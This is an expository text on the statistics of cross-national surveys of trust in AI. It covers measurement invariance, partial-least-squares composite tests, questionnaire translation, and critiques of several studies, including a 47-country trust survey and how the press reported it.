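Sun and colleagues also looked for the factors in the combined data from both countries. Combining the data can create correlations that exist in neither country. Suppose two items are unrelated within each country, but the average answer to both is one standard deviation higher in China. If the combined sample has equal numbers from each country, the items will correlate at .20, because a person who scores high on one is more likely to be Chinese and therefore to score high on the other. The samples did differ widely in the exploratory survey, where Chinese participants rated the importance of generative AI in their daily lives at 5.58 on average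 and Americans at 2.94. A good fit in the combined sample is therefore weak evidence that the same four factors exist in each country.

### Same structure, same loadings, same intercepts

Measurement invariance has several levels, which follow from the equation for a single answer (intercept + loading × construct + error). Errors average out in a large group, so for each country:

average answer = intercept + loading × average trust

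Two countries can differ in average trust, but also in the intercept, in the loading, or in which items reflect which construct.

Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in every group. It would fail if "My needs and desires are very important to AI" reflected affective trust in China but benevolence in the United States. If it holds, researchers can say that people in both countries distinguish the same kinds of trust, but cannot yet compare their scores.

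Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Suppose each extra unit of trust goes with one more hour of chatbot use a week in both countries, but an item has a loading of 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other. Ignoring error, an extra point on the item will go with 1.25 more hours in the first country and 2.5 in the second, even though trust has the same relation to use in both. Equal loadings remove this distortion, so researchers can compare how trust relates to other variables and how much it varies within each country.

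Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. When researchers subtract one country's average answer from the other's, the intercepts cancel, leaving the loading multiplied by the difference in trust.

Suppose people in two countries trust AI equally, and a four-item scale has the same loadings in both. Three items also have equal intercepts, but the fourth has an intercept of 3.0 in one country and 3.5 in the other, perhaps because one translation is milder. The countries' average scores will then differ by 0.5 points on that item and by 0.125 on the whole scale, even though trust is the same. A larger sample only makes this false gap look more certain. With 700 people in each country and a standard deviation of 0.85 for the scale average, a gap of 0.125 would be statistically significant (p = .006).

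| Level | What must be equal | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The structure of trust |
| Metric | Also the loadings | The spread of trust and its relations with other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trust |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Reliability, and raw averages in some further cases |

The last row matters when people choose from a few ordered answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) shows that with such answers, scalar invariance is enough to compare factor means (the averages the model estimates for the construct) but not always enough to compare raw averages. Composites need different tests.

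Even a test of scalar invariance can't detect a shift that all the items share, such as a national habit of agreeing with statements, because it only detects items that behave differently from the others. If all four intercepts in the example rose by 0.5, the model would still fit perfectly, and the whole rise would be counted as higher trust.

### Passing and failing the test

To test invariance, researchers fit the model to all countries together several times. Each time, they force another set of parameters to be equal across countries and check how much worse the model fits. A significance test is too strict, because in large samples it rejects invariance over trivial differences. Sun and colleagues instead accepted a level of invariance if CFI fell by no more than .010 and RMSEA rose by no more than .015. In a long scale, one badly shifted item may hardly affect either index.

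Whether a scale passes a test of equivalence across countries can depend on the third decimal place of a fit index. In *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide* (2026), Oksanen, Osma and colleagues measured confidence in learning to use AI with five items in 12 countries. CFI fell by .009 when they constrained the intercepts to be equal across countries, so the scale passed. They had relaxed the RMSEA limits, arguing that the index is sensitive to large samples and many groups. On a scale from 5 to 35, national averages ran from 19.3 in Japan to 28.7 in Brazil. A few intercepts that differ between countries are unlikely to explain a gap of more than nine points, but they could easily explain the half point between Italy (22.3) and Australia (21.8).

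Talik and colleagues had a clearer result with their four-item attitude scale in Poland, Britain and the United States. They had to let the loading for the statement that AI is positive for humanity differ between countries. When they then constrained the intercepts to be equal, CFI fell by .025 and RMSEA rose by about .06, so they advised against comparing national averages.

On a scale from 1 to 10, Poles agreed more than Britons that AI would improve their lives (5.35 against 5.06) but less that they would use it in future (5.83 against 6.19). The four-item averages were almost identical, at 5.46 and 5.48. From the averages alone, the two publics would appear to have the same attitude, but which country seems more positive depends on the question. Talik and colleagues took the British and American answers from a study published in 2023, so the passage of time, as well as language or culture,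 may explain some of these differences.

### What the Chinese and American scores allow

The Human-AI Trust Scale falls between these two cases. Sun and colleagues found the same structure and equal loadings in China and the United States, but they had to let the intercepts of some items differ. They leave the details, including how many intercepts they freed, to a supplement. They still conclude that the scale has "measurement invariance across cultural and gender groups". This claim is fair for men and women, where CFI changed by less than .005 at every step, but too strong for the two countries.

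Equal loadings are enough for researchers to examine, for example, whether competence trust is more closely related to frequency of use in China than in the United States. To compare average trust, they would have to use factor means from the model with the freed intercepts, because raw averages would still contain the shifts, like the false gap of 0.125 in the example.

This restriction affects one of the article's main findings. Sun and colleagues sorted participants into six profiles by their scores on the four factors. The largest profile, 53.7 per cent of the sample, combined high trust with low perceived risk. Americans' odds of being in this profile rather than the moderate one were about half those of Chinese participants (odds ratio .49). But the sorting appears to use unadjusted scores, so if Chinese participants found some items easier to agree with, more of them would be placed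 in the high-trust profile even if they trusted AI no more than Americans did.

The results for three smaller profiles are also confusing. Sun and colleagues first interpret odds ratios of 3.8 to 6.9 as showing that Americans were less likely to belong to these profiles, but later say Americans were more common in nearly every profile except the largest. The later interpretation fits the odds ratios better.

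The samples are a separate problem, which equal intercepts would not solve.

| Confirmatory survey | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Source of participants | Credamo, a Chinese online panel | Prolific |
| Average age | 31.7 | 41.7 |
| Women | 68% | 52% |
| Frequency of use (average rating) | 3.98 | 4.74 |
| Importance of generative AI in daily life (average rating) | 5.77 | 4.87 |

The difference in the share of women probably matters little, since Sun and colleagues found no significant gender difference in trust. The differences in age and use matter more. A 31-year-old may find it easier than a 42-year-old to call AI a close friend, in either country. The survey also excluded people who had never used generative AI, so its averages describe only users, not the general public.

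The two American samples also differed from each other. Their average rating of generative AI's importance was 2.94 in the exploratory survey and 4.87 in the confirmatory one, although both surveys took place between November 2024 and April 2025. This difference more likely reflects a change in who took part, or in how the researchers asked the question, than a change in American opinion. As a result, the gap between the countries shrank from 2.64 points to 0.90. If recruitment can move a national average that far, a modest difference in trust between two online panels is weak evidence that the two countries differ.

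### Partial invariance, alignment and approximate invariance

Sun and colleagues let some intercepts differ between countries, an approach called partial invariance. *Approximate Measurement Invariance*, a book chapter, describes the method as treating small differences between groups as exactly zero and leaving large ones free. A common rule requires at least two items per factor to keep equal loadings and intercepts. Only these items affect the estimated difference between the countries' averages, but a freed item still helps to measure differences between people within each country.

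In the four-item example, the method gives the right answer. Three items show no gap and one shows a gap of 0.5, so the model frees that item and estimates no difference in trust.

If two items show no gap and two show a gap of 0.5, it is much less clear whether trust differs between the countries. Trust may be equal, with two items that are easier to agree with in one country, or it may differ by 0.5 (taking every loading as 1), with the other two items harder to agree with in the more trusting country. Both explanations fit the data equally well, so researchers need other evidence, such as interviews about how people understood the statements. Lai, Liu and Tse (2022) warn in *Adjusting for partial invariance in latent parameter estimation* that a search for faulty items can flag the wrong ones and so add bias instead of removing it.

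With the alignment method, researchers don't have to choose the faulty items by hand. *Partial invariance in JASP*, a set of lecture notes, describes its two stages. Researchers first fit a model in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. The computer then adjusts the countries' averages and spreads until most loadings and intercepts are as similar as possible, while a few may differ a lot. The method resembles partial invariance with an automatic search, and it also assumes that most items work properly. The notes advise against it for fewer than about ten groups, so it suits a large international survey better than a comparison of China with the United States.

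Approximate invariance instead assumes that nearly all items differ a little between countries. In *Facing off with Scylla and Charybdis* (2013), these differences only have to be close to zero, and researchers state in advance how close they expect them to be. A variance of .01, for example, means that they expect 95 per cent of the differences to lie between about −0.2 and +0.2. In simulations with many small differences, this approach recovered the true difference in averages better than full or partial invariance. It would be a poor choice for one badly translated item, because a difference of, say, 0.5 is far outside the expected range.

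The choice of method can change the estimated gap in trust. The table again takes every loading as 1.

| Gaps on the four items | Estimate if most items must agree | Estimate if every item counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 |

Partial invariance and alignment lead to the middle column, while approximate invariance leads towards the right-hand column because it spreads the disagreement over all the items.

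### Is invariance necessary at all?

Many methodologists hold that averages can be compared only if a scale meets scalar invariance. Surveys of many countries rarely meet it, so enforcing it strictly would rule out much comparative research. The political scientist Christian Welzel has objected to this requirement for years. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) complained that scholars disqualify constructs for lacking "internal coherence" even when these have strong "external linkages" with the things they should predict. On this view, if countries with higher trust scores also use chatbots more and worry about them less, the scores are informative even if the items don't work the same way in every country.

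Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, also pointed out that answer scales have a top and a bottom, so answers in a country with a very high average have little room to vary. If half of a population agrees with a yes-or-no item, the item's standard deviation is 0.50, but if 95 per cent agree, it is only 0.22. Items with so little variation correlate differently, so the invariance test can fail even when everyone understood the questions in the same way.

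Some of the Chinese and American data fit this explanation. In the confirmatory survey, Chinese participants rated generative AI as more important than Americans did, and their ratings had a smaller standard deviation (0.78 against 1.78). But a ceiling cannot explain the results on a technology acceptance scale, where the two averages were nearly the same (52.6 and 52.2) and the Chinese standard deviation was still less than half the American one (3.1 against 6.8). The Chinese panel may have been more uniform, or its members may have avoided extreme answers.

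Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, raised three objections to the work of Welzel and colleagues. First, Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical justification for treating values as composites, whose items need not be correlated. Second, they overlook factor models for ordered answers, which can handle averages near the end of a scale. Third, they use correlations with other variables to show that scores are comparable, although using correlations this way already assumes that the scores are comparable.

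Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) make a related point in the title of their paper, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. Suppose true trust in five countries is 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, and chatbot use rises in equal steps with it. Suppose also that a mildly worded translation adds 0.6 to the middle country's score. Measured trust still correlates at .95 with use, an excellent external linkage, but the middle country, now at 3.6, ranks above the country at 3.5, whose people are more trusting. A strong correlation across many countries can support a general claim that trust and use go together without supporting a claim about any particular pair of countries.

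In their reply, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel and his co-authors repeated that a failed test does not prove that people understood the questions differently. They are right, and a failed test should prompt a search for the cause, but the averages may still not be comparable. A ceiling also hides differences between people at the top of the scale, so it can distort an average even when every respondent understood the items.

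Some statisticians reject the requirement because they think two countries can have a meaningful average difference even if they differ more on some items than on others, just as a drug can have a meaningful average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. On this view, the items in a questionnaire define what it measures, so dropping one because it behaves differently changes the construct. If Americans are especially doubtful about the accuracy of AI's information, that doubt may be part of their lower trust rather than a fault in the item. Partial invariance also becomes awkward with three or more countries, because researchers may free different items in each and so compare each pair of countries on a different set.

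The worked example assumed that people in both countries trusted AI equally, which no researcher could know. The gap of 0.125 is an error if the item with the higher intercept has a milder translation, but it is part of the real difference in trust if people in one country believe more of what AI tells them. The statistics are the same in both cases, so researchers have to decide by examining the translation and asking respondents what they had in mind.

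Researchers can also report how much the result depends on the choice of items. The four gaps of 0, 0, 0 and 0.5 have an average of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Treating the items as a sample of those the researchers might have used gives a standard error of 0.25 divided by the square root of four, or 0.125. The average gap equals its standard error, so even researchers who count every item equally have no good reason to report a difference between the countries.

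Welzel's external linkages cannot test the scale with only China and the United States. Two points always lie on a straight line, so national trust would correlate perfectly with national use, positively or negatively, whatever the scores measured. A more useful check would be to match Chinese and American participants on age and frequency of use, then test the intercepts again. If the same items still differed, translation or culture would be a more likely cause than the age difference between the panels.

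## One trust scale in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia

Sun and colleagues tested their scale with a factor model. Many chatbot researchers instead use partial least squares, whose composites (weighted sums of items) need a different test. In *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale*, Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas (2025) ran that test on a trust questionnaire in five countries, and only three of the ten pairs of countries passed.

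### Eleven statements about police cameras

The Human-Computer Trust Scale has 11 statements, which people rate from 1 to 5. Researchers insert the name of the technology they are studying, and Beltrão and colleagues inserted facial recognition for identifying dangerous people. They chose it because no country had adopted it widely, so respondents would have little experience with it. A study of chatbots would lack that advantage, because people in one country may have used them for years while people in another have barely tried them.

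| Part of the scale | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3 | "Facial recognition systems are competent and effective in identifying dangerous individuals" |
| Benevolence | 3 | "Facial recognition systems will act in my best interest" |
| Perceived risk | 3 | "It is risky to interact with facial recognition systems" |
| Structural assurance (belief in legal and technical safeguards) | 2 | "I can trust facial recognition systems", because AI is "robust and safe" |

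Three more items measured trust itself, including "I can trust the outcomes of facial recognition systems". The structural assurance item in the table is almost the same statement, which probably explains part of the correlation between structural assurance and trust (.62 to .73, depending on the country). The benevolence items come from research on online firms and fit police cameras poorly, because few people can have a view on whether a camera is "interested in understanding my needs and preferences".

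In 2023 and 2024, Beltrão and colleagues showed 586 people a two-minute video about police facial recognition in China and London, then gave them the questionnaire. They recruited through local institutions and their own contacts, and the samples were very different.

| | Brazil | Singapore | Malaysia | Estonia | Mongolia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 133 | 109 | 107 | 117 | 120 |
| Aged 18–24 | 70% | 2% | 71% | 12% | 44% |
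| Women | 31% | 67% | 43% | 60% | 62% |
| Languages besides English | Portuguese | Chinese, Tamil, Malay | Chinese, Malay | Estonian | Mongolian, Chinese |

Before the comparison, Beltrão and colleagues checked whether each construct accounted for at least half of the variance in each of its items, and two items failed. For "I must be cautious when using facial recognition systems", perceived risk accounted for 31 per cent in Malaysia and none in Mongolia. The wording may explain this, since people walk past police cameras and do not use them. A person can also think caution is sensible without expecting harm. The other item, the statement that the systems have all the functions one would expect from AI, fell short in Singapore (46 per cent) and Estonia (41 per cent).

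The researchers dropped both items in every country, which left nine. Even then, perceived risk accounted for only 39 per cent of the variance in Malaysians' answers to "It is risky to interact with facial recognition systems".

### A test for composites

Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2016), in *Testing measurement invariance of composites using partial least squares*, introduced the procedure, which has three steps.

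| Step | What must be the same in both countries | What researchers can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance | The items, the treatment of the data and the software settings | Go on to the next step |
| Compositional invariance | The composite that the software builds from the items | Compare path coefficients |
| Equal means and variances | The average score and its spread | Merge the two samples |

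In MICOM, configural invariance involves no statistical test. *Measurement Invariance Assessment (MICOM)*, a guide from the maker of the partial least squares program SmartPLS, notes that running MICOM in SmartPLS usually establishes this step automatically. A composite can pass this step even if one of its items measures nothing. Configural invariance is a stronger condition in a factor model, because the model has to fit the answers in each country.

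Compositional invariance concerns the items' weights. Suppose the software weights two items equally in one country, but at 80 and 20 per cent in another. To see how much this matters, the software scores everyone from both countries with each set of weights and correlates the two sets of scores. If the items correlate at .50, the scores will correlate at .945.

To test whether .945 is too low, the software shuffles the country labels at random, so that the groups differ only by chance, and calculates new weights and a new correlation. It repeats this many times (1,000 in the five-country study). If the real correlation is below 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the composite differs between the countries.

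The last step uses shuffling to compare averages and variances. SmartPLS has corrected the 2016 article's instruction to check whether the range of shuffled differences includes zero. That range centres on zero, so the countries would almost always appear equal. Researchers should instead check whether the range includes the observed difference between the countries.

None of the three steps tests item intercepts, so a composite can pass the second step even if a mild translation has raised its average in one country. Passing that step therefore supports comparing paths between countries, but not averages. Researchers call this result "partial measurement invariance", which is confusing because in factor models the term means that researchers have let some loadings or intercepts differ between groups.

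The procedure matters for chatbot research because much of it relies on composites. *Multigroup Analysis in Information Systems Research using PLS-PM* describes partial least squares as arguably the most widespread estimator of its kind. *Decoding User Intentions Towards AI Chatbot Services Under the Impact of Social Influences*, for example, used partial least squares to study whether 332 Vietnamese students intended to keep using AI chatbots. If researchers repeated that survey in another country and found a stronger path from social influence, the students there might be more open to influence, or the software might have built a different composite.

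### Three pairs out of ten

The table shows which composites differed significantly between each pair of countries.

| Pair | Composites that differed (p-value) |
|---|---|
| Brazil and Singapore | None |
| Singapore and Estonia | None |
| Malaysia and Mongolia | None |
| Singapore and Mongolia | Trust (.047) |
| Brazil and Mongolia | Trust (.045) |
| Singapore and Malaysia | Trust (.036) |
| Brazil and Estonia | Benevolence (.019) |
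| Estonia and Mongolia | Structural assurance (.003) |
| Malaysia and Estonia | Perceived risk (.003), trust (.008) |
| Brazil and Malaysia | Trust (.002), perceived risk (.009), benevolence (.011) |

These results cannot all be right. If the benevolence composite is the same in Brazil and Singapore, and the same in Singapore and Estonia, it must also be the same in Brazil and Estonia, but the test found a difference there. Either that difference is a false positive, or at least one of the other two pairs also differs and the samples were too small to detect it. With little more than 100 people per country, the test can miss real differences.

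Some of the failures are also doubtful. With 1,000 shuffles, a p-value near .05 has a standard error of about .007, so rerunning the test could move .045 or .047 above the threshold. Each pair also went through five tests, and failing any one counted as a failure. At a threshold of .01, which corrects for the five tests, seven pairs would pass. Malaysia would still differ from Brazil and Estonia on both perceived risk and trust, which is consistent with the problems with the risk items there.

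Among the pairs that passed, the largest difference in paths was between Brazil and Singapore. The path from competence to trust was .145 in Brazil and .414 in Singapore (p = .011 for the difference). But the three pairs allow 12 comparisons of paths, and even if there were no real differences, at least one p-value this low would turn up about one time in eight. The Brazilians were also mostly of student age and the Singaporeans almost all older, so any real difference could be between generations rather than countries.

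Every pair of countries differed significantly in the average of at least one composite. Beltrão and colleagues suggest that people in different countries perceive trust in technology differently, but a shift in intercepts between countries would also make the averages differ.

The researchers also compared the countries' scores on Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. Singapore and Estonia passed the test together but score very differently on uncertainty avoidance (8 and 60). The researchers therefore turned to individualism, on which these two countries score highest of the five. They call this speculative, and rightly so, because with six dimensions to choose from, one will nearly always fit.

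### From one language to another

Beltrão and colleagues used the scale in seven languages but compared results only by country, so a fault in the Tamil translation, for instance, would have looked like a difference between Singapore and the other countries. They checked their translations by back-translation, as most chatbot researchers do.

Ma and colleagues describe this process for their Chinese chatbot questionnaire. A researcher and a professional translator each translated the English items into Chinese, then agreed on one version. Another translator translated it back into English, and an English speaker who knew no Chinese compared the result with the original. Six experts then reviewed the Chinese wording, and 15 people tried the questionnaire and explained in interviews which items were unclear.

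The published list of items pairs an English statement that the chatbot "informs me of any possible privacy issues" with a Chinese one about receiving the right amount of information. This is probably a copying error in the article, because the English statement appears again next to its correct translation. Anyone who reused the list but couldn't read Chinese would not notice the mismatch.

Back-translation can hide a mistake because the person who compares the versions reads only the original language. Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give the example of "I have felt downhearted and depressed". The German translation used "depressiv", which suggests a clinical illness more than a low mood. A translator translated this back as "I've felt low and depressed", which looks correct. English also has only one common word for "you", so an English back-translation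 doesn't show whether the translation used a formal or informal "you".

Back-translation can also make a sound translation look wrong. In another of their examples, a sound translation of "a club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation". Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, examined the method's use in a 2012 European survey. People who compared the same texts found different flaws, and native speakers who read the translations directly found many problems that back-translation had missed. Dept, in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys*, points out that Richard Brislin, who described the method in the 1970s, also described its shortcomings.

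*Overview* (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016), a set of guidelines for international surveys, recommends team translation instead of back-translation. Two or more translators work independently, then discuss their versions with reviewers who know the subject and questionnaire design. An adjudicator makes the final decisions, and the team tests the questionnaire on respondents and records the reasons for its choices. Unlike in back-translation, several people who can read the translated text check it directly.

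In an English–German comparison, team translation removed all 29 known problems in the first drafts, while back-translation left 22. But when researchers tested both versions of 15 questions on respondents, the answers to only five differed significantly, and a leftover error clearly caused only one of these differences. Many translation errors therefore probably do little harm to the statistics, but it is hard to know in advance which ones will be harmful.

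The answer options need to be translated as carefully as the statements. Mohler and colleagues cite an analysis of health surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States, in which inconsistent translations of the option "fair" changed how people rated their own health. In a trust survey, a mild translation of "strongly agree" could raise the answers to every item, and an invariance test would not detect this shift.

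Even a correct translation may not mean the same thing to everyone. Researchers can check this in cognitive interviews, in which people think aloud or explain an answer, or by adding open questions to an online survey. *Translating Answers to Open-ended Survey Questions* (Behr, 2015) describes a study that asked people in six countries what they understood by "civil disobedience". Those who associated it with violence and destruction were mainly Canadians and Americans, and this association affected their answers to the survey question. The question was originally in English, which most people in both countries speak, so better translation alone would not have solved the problem.

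Machine translation, which researchers also used for the seven-country survey of emotional support from chatbots, still needs an expert to correct it. *The Influence of Translator Backgrounds and Machine Translation on Statistical Properties of Surveys* (Tsai, Lechner and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 German versions of one English questionnaire. Half came from professional translators and half from social scientists, who either started from scratch or corrected a machine's draft. About 250 people answered each version.

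Average answers differed between the German versions, sometimes substantially. The corrected machine translations gave results closer to those of the official translation and to one another. Versions that social scientists translated from scratch were more likely to give unusual results, which is a concern for chatbot researchers who translate their own scales. But when people failed to notice a machine's error, the answers were systematically biased. People correcting the same draft can all miss the same mistake, while independent translators tend to make different ones.

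### Words without a close match

Some English distinctions are hard to keep in translation. Jian, Bisantz and Drury's automation scale includes both "I can trust the AI" and "I am confident in the AI". In French, "confiance" means both trust and confidence, so a translator may have to repeat the statement or choose a word with a different meaning.

Translators can also lose a distinction that the other language can express. In *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale*, AlShakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues measured attitudes to language models in general ("I trust them") and to the model a person uses most ("I trust it"). The two statements in each of the five pairs became identical in Chinese, although Chinese has a plural pronoun. Only the instructions told the 576 respondents which models they were rating. Anyone who skipped the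 instructions would have rated the same five statements twice, making the two attitudes seem more alike than they are.

Privacy is harder to translate. Japanese borrowed the English word as "puraibashī", and Russian has no single everyday noun for it, so translators choose between phrases for private life, confidentiality and the protection of personal data. People can still have the idea without a native word for it. Adams, Murata and Orito (2009), in *The Japanese Sense of Information Privacy*, reject the claim that privacy is alien to Japanese society. For a chatbot survey, it is probably safer to describe a specific act, as in "I worry that the company will show my messages to other people", than to ask about "privacy", because the word may not mean the same thing everywhere.

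### The same person in two languages

People who speak two languages may answer differently in each, even when both translations are good. In *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, Harzing (2005) gave 3,419 students in 24 countries a questionnaire about values, jobs and course choices, either in English or in their own language. Their answers differed considerably less between countries when the questionnaire was in English. Beltrão and colleagues offered an English version in all five of their countries, so some real differences may have shrunk in the same way.

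Pérez and Tavits (2017), in *Language Shapes People's Time Perspective and Support for Future-Oriented Policies*, interviewed bilingual people in Estonia in either Estonian or Russian, chosen at random. Those interviewed in Estonian, which does not require a separate future tense, supported policies with long-term benefits more strongly. The interview language did not make this difference for a policy with no obvious connection to time. Because the language was chosen at random, this is good evidence that language can change an answer, but the results also suggest that the effect depends on the question. Neither study was about AI, so the size of any effect on trust in chatbots is unknown.

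### Trainee teachers in Germany, serving teachers in Turkey

Polat and Renner (2026), in *Psychometric Validation and Preliminary Cross Cultural Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Perception Scale*, translated a 14-item German scale into Turkish. They used a factor model to compare 184 trainee teachers in Germany with 263 serving teachers in Turkey.

The structure and loadings were similar in both groups. When the researchers also constrained the intercepts to be equal, the comparative fit index fell only from .957 to .951, which would pass the rule Sun and colleagues used. But chi-square rose by 34.6 for the ten extra constraints, a highly significant increase, and freeing the intercepts of four items removed almost all of it. Those items had a clear problem that the small fall in the fit index did not reveal.

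| Subscale | Items | Intercepts freed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 4 | 3 | 0.40 higher in Germany |
| Enjoyment | 3 | 0 | 0.26 higher in Turkey |
| Perceived value | 5 | 1 | Not significant |
| Perceived risk | 2 | 0 | 0.59 higher in Germany |

The difference in acceptance depends on a single item, because the other three had different intercepts in the two countries. The common rule requires at least two items with equal intercepts, so Polat and Renner rightly advise caution. Among the Turkish teachers, perceived value also overlapped almost completely with acceptance and enjoyment, with heterotrait-monotrait ratios of about .96. This overlap makes it odd that acceptance was higher in Germany but enjoyment was higher in Turkey. Differences between individual items may partly explain this.

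Language, workplace and career stage could each have shifted the answers to the freed items. One item in the English version is "I believe it is appropriate that chatbots are used at universities", but the Turkish version means "I support" their use in higher education, which is a stronger commitment. The trainees were also at university themselves, while the Turkish teachers worked in schools. Another freed item, "Using chatbots makes my learning experience valuable", suits a student better than a teacher with 15 years of experience.

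The same problem affects the largest difference, which is in perceived risk. Both risk items express worry about personal data, so the subscale measures privacy concern. Polat and Renner attribute the higher German score mainly to the importance of data protection in German law and culture. But more than half of the Turkish teachers were over 40, and 45 per cent had taught for more than 15 years, while the Germans were still students. The table shows three ways the same gap could arise, assuming for simplicity that the translation had no effect.

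| Contribution to the gap | Country only | Career stage only | Opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being German rather than Turkish | 0.59 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Being a trainee rather than a serving teacher | 0 | 0.59 | −0.30 |
| Total | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

No analysis of these two groups can separate the three explanations, because all the German participants were trainees and all the Turkish participants were serving teachers. Measurement invariance would not help, since even perfect items would measure the combined effect of country and career stage. Polat and Renner acknowledge the difference between the samples and call their comparison preliminary.

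Researchers could separate the effect of country from that of career stage by surveying both trainees and serving teachers in each country. To isolate the effect of language, they could recruit teachers in Germany who speak both German and Turkish, and randomly assign each one the German or the Turkish questionnaire. The two groups would then match on country and, on average, on career stage, so any difference beyond chance would come from the language or the translation.

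## Trust in AI in 47 countries

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, with 1,001 to 1,098 people in each, for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The survey ran from November 2024 to mid-January 2025. They aimed for a cross-section of adults in every country, whereas Polat and Renner's two samples differed in career stage as well as country. The team worked at the University of Melbourne, and the accounting firm KPMG helped fund the study.

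Everyone first read a short definition of AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to answer about generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, AI that helps managers decide whom to hire or promote, or AI in general. Because the assignment was random, differences between the four groups reflect the applications rather than the people. Only about a quarter of the sample answered about generative AI, which includes chatbots. In that group, 44 per cent were willing to trust it, close to the overall figure of 46 per cent.

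### One survey, three headlines

The questionnaire measures trust separately from the beliefs behind it, as Mayer and colleagues recommended. Seven items measure trust as willingness to rely on AI's output, share information with it and "trust AI systems". Nine items measure perceived trustworthiness, and a separate measure covers acceptance.

| Construct | Sample wording | Who counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
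| Trust | A question on willingness to rely on what an AI system provides | At least "somewhat willing", on a seven-point scale | 46% |
| Perceived trustworthiness | "I believe most AI applications: Produce output that is accurate" | At least "somewhat agree", on a seven-point scale | 58% |
| Acceptance | "To what extent do you accept/approve the use of AI" | At least "moderately", on a five-point scale | 72% |

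Acceptance is the highest of the three measures largely because it has a lower cut-off. The researchers counted only people above the middle of the scale for trust and trustworthiness, but for acceptance they also counted the 39 per cent who chose the middle option, "moderately". If they had counted only "highly" and "completely", acceptance would have been 33 per cent, the lowest of the three. Trust would rise to 65 per cent if it included the 19 per cent who were neither willing nor unwilling.

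The difference between 46 and 72 per cent does not show that a quarter of the public accepts AI without trusting it, because the two figures use different cut-offs. Both cut-offs are defensible, since someone who moderately accepts AI does accept it to some extent, and someone who is neither willing nor unwilling has not committed either way.

The difference between trust and trustworthiness is easier to interpret, because both scales have seven points and the same cut-off. Gillespie and colleagues attribute it to the risk people take when they rely on a system, which they don't take by only believing that it is accurate. The agree–disagree format of the trustworthiness items may also have raised the 58 per cent figure somewhat.

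The two scales correlated at .79. If each had a reliability of .90, the constructs would correlate at about .88, which is a marginal problem under Rönkkö and Cho's guideline. Most people who score high on one scale therefore score high on the other, but countries can still rank differently. Norway and Türkiye have the same average for trust (4.4 out of 7), but Türkiye has a higher average for trustworthiness (5.3 against 4.7). People in Lithuania trust AI less than people in Singapore do (3.7 against 4.3) but accept it slightly more (3.2 against 3.1 out of 5).

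Each headline figure also combines different attitudes. The 58 per cent figure combines views of AI's technical ability, which 65 per cent endorsed, with views of its safety and ethics, which 52 per cent endorsed. The trust scale combines relying on AI with sharing information with it, which a privacy researcher would call willingness to disclose. For healthcare AI, 57 per cent were willing to share information but only 48 per cent were willing to rely on the output. Patients are used to giving doctors information, so their willingness to share it may have little to do with AI.

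Healthcare was the most trusted application in 42 of the 47 countries. In contrast, *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2023 survey of internet users in 35 countries, in which medicine came last of four roles, behind companionship, mental health advice and teaching. The wording probably explains the difference, because a person can accept AI that helps a doctor but refuse AI that replaces one. Gillespie and colleagues described a tool that informs doctors' decisions, whereas the 2023 statement was "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor".

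### What the press made of it

In the survey, 58 per cent of respondents viewed AI as trustworthy, but Reuters' *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* reported that 58 per cent viewed it as "untrustworthy". The mistake is understandable, because only a minority were willing to trust AI, which seems inconsistent with a majority finding it trustworthy unless one knows that these are separate scales.

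The University of Melbourne's own press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, contains a subtler error. It states that more than half of people are "unwilling to trust AI", but only 35 per cent were unwilling. Reaching a majority requires adding the 19 per cent in the middle, some of whom may never have had to decide. Gillespie and colleagues call the combined 54 per cent "wary", a vaguer word that fits the answers better.

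Every country contributed about a thousand people, so these percentages don't describe the world's population. Estonia counts as much as India, which has roughly a thousand times as many inhabitants. Weighting by population would raise the 46 per cent considerably, since 76 per cent of the Indian sample and 68 per cent of the Chinese sample were willing to trust AI.

### The gap between emerging and advanced economies

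In the 17 countries that the International Monetary Fund classes as emerging economies, 57 per cent of people were willing to trust AI, against 39 per cent in the 30 advanced economies. Both groups' figures were much higher for trustworthiness (69 against 52 per cent) and acceptance (84 against 65 per cent), but the gap between the groups was about as wide.

The trust gap between emerging and advanced economies looks smaller in scale points than in the share of people above a cut-off. The published national averages have a mean of 4.47 in the emerging economies and 3.83 in the advanced ones, a difference of 0.64 on a seven-point scale. These means fall on either side of the midpoint of 4, where a modest shift in answers moves many people over the cut-off. Much of the difference also comes from Nigeria, India, China, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Without these six countries,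 the emerging economies average 4.19 and the gap shrinks to 0.36.

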